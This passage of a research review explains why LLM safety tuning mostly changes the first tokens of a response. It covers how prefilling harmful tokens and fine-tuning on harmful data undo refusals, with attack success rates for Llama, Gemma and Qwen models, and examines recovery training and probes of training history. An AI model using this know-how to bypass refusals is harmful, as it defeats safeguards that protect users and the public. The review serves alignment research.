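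$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{w}P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it has no upper limit. Suppose the first word of a response can only be "Sorry" or "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the base model 20% and 80%. The divergence is:

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx1.354-0.208=1.146$$

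Suppose that later in the response the choice is between "then" and "next", with probabilities of 60% and 40% in the aligned model and 50% each in the base model. The divergence is only about 0.02. It also depends on the order of the models, and swapping them in the first example gives 1.36.

The chat models would not write the harmful answers needed to measure this on harmful text, so Qi and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards to write one for each of the 330 requests. They then gave the base and chat models each request with part of its answer and compared the models' predictions for the next token. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

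A model can look safe even if safety tuning changes only its prediction of the first word. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first word multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that word. In the extreme case, safety tuning lowers the first probability for a harmful answer to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model then never gives that answer, although its predictions after the first word have not changed.

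The divergence reflects instruction tuning as well as safety tuning, because a chat model has had both. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the tokens a Llama base model favoured more than the chat model did in harmful contexts were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had seen the difference between base and chat models fade during a response outside safety-specific settings. Some fading is likely for any pair of models, since a long passage narrows what can plausibly come next.

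### Why training might change only the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people who write example responses for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Second, in reinforcement learning, the developer scores responses that the model produces, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the developer to penalise.

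*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical proof of the second reason. Suppose half of a model's responses open with a refusal and are harmless, and the other half open with "Sure" and are harmful. Before the first word, the expected harm is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After it, the expected harm is either 0 or 1, and no later word can change it. Young proves that positions after the harm is decided contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm, which training uses to adjust the model's parameters. Standard training therefore leaves those positions as they were in the base model.

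The proof assumes that the opening completely determines how harmful the response is, but in practice a model can start to help and then stop. For these cases, Young also has a weaker result, which shows that a position with little influence on harm can receive only a weak training signal.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a written refusal and a written harmful answer, and measured how well the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models predicted each next token. For both kinds of response, the predictions improved sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already continue it fairly well, so training has less to correct. Their theorem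 assumes that the base model is almost certain of each later token. The measured probabilities were well short of that, though Lyu and colleagues argue that even 50% is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible.

If either explanation is right, more training of the same kind will not make alignment much deeper. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) gives some support to Young's account. It describes a model trained to write an assessment before giving a decision. The difference between the model's aligned and unaligned versions was spread across the assessment, peaked near the word that gives the decision, and then faded. Training seems to have changed the model most around the point where it decides, which for an ordinary chat model is the start of the response.

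### What the idea explains

Shallow alignment helps explain why further training on harmless data can undo refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, its ASR on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens of a response and a much weaker one on changes to later tokens, the ASR rose to only 3.2%. The summaries were almost as good, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries.

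The same penalty worked even when the training data was harmful. After training on 100 harmful examples, the ASR was 88.9% without the penalty and 4.6% with it. This is better evidence for the importance of the opening than the divergence measurements, because it shows that limiting how much training could change the opening changed the model's behaviour. However, Gemma's chat model lost almost no safety from the dialogue training even without the penalty (its ASR went from 1.8% to 2.0%), so models are not all equally fragile.

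The idea also fits the finding that a model with a perfect score on single responses can give harmful answers when someone asks many times. An occasional unusual opening would be enough to produce a harmful answer, since little after it would steer the model back to a refusal.

### What the idea leaves out

Golchin and Wetter's rewording results need another explanation. A model that answers a reworded request has probably failed to treat it as harmful, and making refusals extend further into a response would not fix that. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, use "shallow" for this other weakness, rejecting harmful requests without reasoning deeply about them. A model could do well on one kind of depth but not the other. Qi and colleagues say in the published version of their paper that shallow alignment explains various vulnerabilities "though not universally".

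A refusal at the start also doesn't guarantee a safe response. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested a Qwen coding model, further trained on harmful data, on 110 HarmBench requests. In one group of ten requests, nine responses began with a refusal and then turned harmful. The base models in Qi and colleagues' experiment rarely did this after a full refusal opening. The harmful training probably changed how the Qwen model continues after a refusal, so the later part of a response can matter too. Keyword matching would usually count these nine responses as refusals.

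Similar predictions are not enough to show that safety tuning is a thin filter over an unchanged model. KL divergence compares only the models' predictions, and two models could make similar predictions while processing the text differently internally. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence fits the shallow hypothesis in selected models and settings, but does not show that training after pretraining affects only style, or that safety as a whole is an added filter.

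In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) interrupted chat models partway through harmful responses by inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, then read the models' activations at that point. Using these activations, a simple classifier could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy in several model families. Inserting the markers also made many models stop and refuse. The models therefore still had usable information about harm deep into a response, even though they would not normally have acted on it.

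"Shallow" therefore describes the models' behavior better than their internal representations. Pretraining, rather than safety tuning, may have supplied much of the information in those representations, since base models in some families share at least part of the chat models' internal refusal signal.

### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train a model on examples that start badly and then recover. They collected 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the training example was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Such examples rarely occur in normal training data because they read oddly, breaking off in the middle of a harmful answer to say "I cannot fulfill your request". They also mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own original answers,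 to keep it from becoming less useful.

They applied this to the already tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, because Meta had not published the data and methods needed to repeat its safety tuning from the beginning. The KL divergence from the base model rose for later tokens, as intended. When a response already began with five harmful tokens, the original model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time and the retrained one 2.8%. With 40 harmful tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. General usefulness fell only slightly. A judge preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's 49.5% of the time.

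Young's analysis suggests why this works. A penalty for failing to recover gives training something to correct at every position, including those where the harm is already settled. In the idealised version, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the next word begins a recovery. If the base model has a 1% chance of beginning a recovery at a given position, a penalty of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises the chance to 60%.

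Models with near-zero rates on direct requests can still fail under deliberate attack, and recovery training reduces this weakness without removing it.

### Results on newer models

The pattern has also held in several models newer than Llama 2 and the first Gemma. Bach and colleagues measured a divergence for Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI of about 1.8 early in the response and 0.5 later, which is still well above zero. The exact values are uncertain because part of the paper describes comparing the Llama 3.1 base model with the chat model from a different release, Llama 3.

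Newer models were also worse at recovering from a bad start. The table shows how often Bach and colleagues' chat models produced harmful continuations before and after extra training. That training lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did in harmful contexts.

| Chat model | Harmful after a bad start, as released | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
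| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on general-knowledge tests hardly changed. On Llama 2, Qi and colleagues' recovery training did about as well as the new method (0.8% against 0.5%). But Qwen2.5 still continued harmfully in more than two-fifths of cases, so testing only Llama 2 would have made the problem look nearly solved.

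Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a wider range of models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Refusal rates on AdvBench fell from about 100% to below 10% once a response contained 25 harmful tokens. They also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training, which refused 47% to 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens on four lists of requests. The unmodified chat model refused at most 1.3% of the time. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples included at most 100 harmful tokens, so the training seems to carry over partly to longer stretches. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in only the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a later refusal or a response that drifted into harmless text.

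Other methods also change more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference tuning with a version that introduces the training examples in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100, averaged over three models. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports high divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety-related requests but very low divergence on general requests.

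The low divergence on general requests matters because a model that produced nonsense would also differ from its base model at every token. Researchers need to show that the extra divergence makes harmful answers rarer without making ordinary ones worse. In June 2026, Li and colleagues, who favour starting alignment during pretraining, still described deep alignment as an open challenge.

### Same rates, different histories

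If safety tuning leaves much of a model unchanged, two models with the same low ASR might still differ because of what they learned earlier. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, tested this in October with Qwen1.5 models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 requests with safe responses. They trained another copy on harmful responses to the same requests before giving it the same safety training. They repeated the experiment three times at each size.

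All the models then looked safe, as a classifier found between zero and four harmful answers to 960 HarmBench requests across the three runs at each size (320 per run). The researchers next trained every model on harmful responses and retested it during this training. Each cell gives the average ASR for the directly aligned models, then for those with earlier harmful training.

| Harmful examples in the new training | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
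|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% / 0.4% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| 200 | 18.5% / 25.4% | 32.9% / 44.8% | 43.3% / 47.3% |
| 400 | 27.0% / 31.6% | 36.1% / 45.9% | 43.6% / 47.2% |
| 800 | 22.9% / 30.1% | 43.6% / 43.4% | 49.5% / 54.4% |
| 1,000 | 26.7% / 29.6% | 40.7% / 41.0% | 45.8% / 51.5% |

After 200 examples, the models with a harmful history had a higher ASR at every size. The difference was clearest for the 4B model, at about 12 points, but it had disappeared by 800 examples. For the 7B model, the 4-point difference at 200 examples was smaller than the variation between runs, so it could easily be due to chance.

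The increase in both groups is much larger than the difference between them. Even the models with no harmful history went from giving almost no harmful answers to giving them 18.5% to 43.3% of the time after 200 examples. A near-zero ASR was therefore a poor predictor of how well the refusals would survive, whatever the model's history.

The effect of a model's training history may also be partly due to memorization. The harmful responses in the first and last stages came from the same set of 1,000, so the previously exposed models were relearning text they had already seen. Using different harmful responses in the last stage would have shown whether the earlier training left a more general weakness. Maini and colleagues' pretraining experiment avoids this problem because its final training used harmless mathematics. There too, two models that had looked equally safe before the final training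 differed greatly in safety after it.

Yang and colleagues also compared the models' internal states before the new harmful training. Their probe, DangerLens, converts the activations at a given layer into a list of the 20 words they most strongly point towards. A language model counts the words that, given the request, express a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. The researchers did this for 800 requests, at four points in each response. For example, the 4B model had "phishing" on its list while refusing one request. After training on 200 harmful examples, it used the word in a harmful answer to the same request.

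Models with a harmful history had slightly more such words on average. In the middle and later layers, the difference was 0.07 words per list for the 0.5B and 7B models and 0.11 for the 4B model, or roughly one extra word in every 9 to 15 lists. Their counts were higher in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and type of harm.

The measured difference depends on how the probe converts activations into words. In a check on one run per model size, the usual method gave a difference of 0.11 for the smallest model, but a simpler method gave almost exactly zero. For the 4B model, three methods gave 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30. The evidence that history leaves some internal trace is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

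It is also unclear how dangerous these words are. A model has to represent phishing to recognise a request for help with it, so the word's presence during a refusal may reflect recognition rather than readiness to help. Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two by classifying each word's role, but the classifier was given only the request and the word, and the same word can appear in either case. The 4B model had the largest internal difference and the largest early difference in ASR, as we would expect if the probe detected a real weakness, but three sizes of one old model family are too few to establish that.
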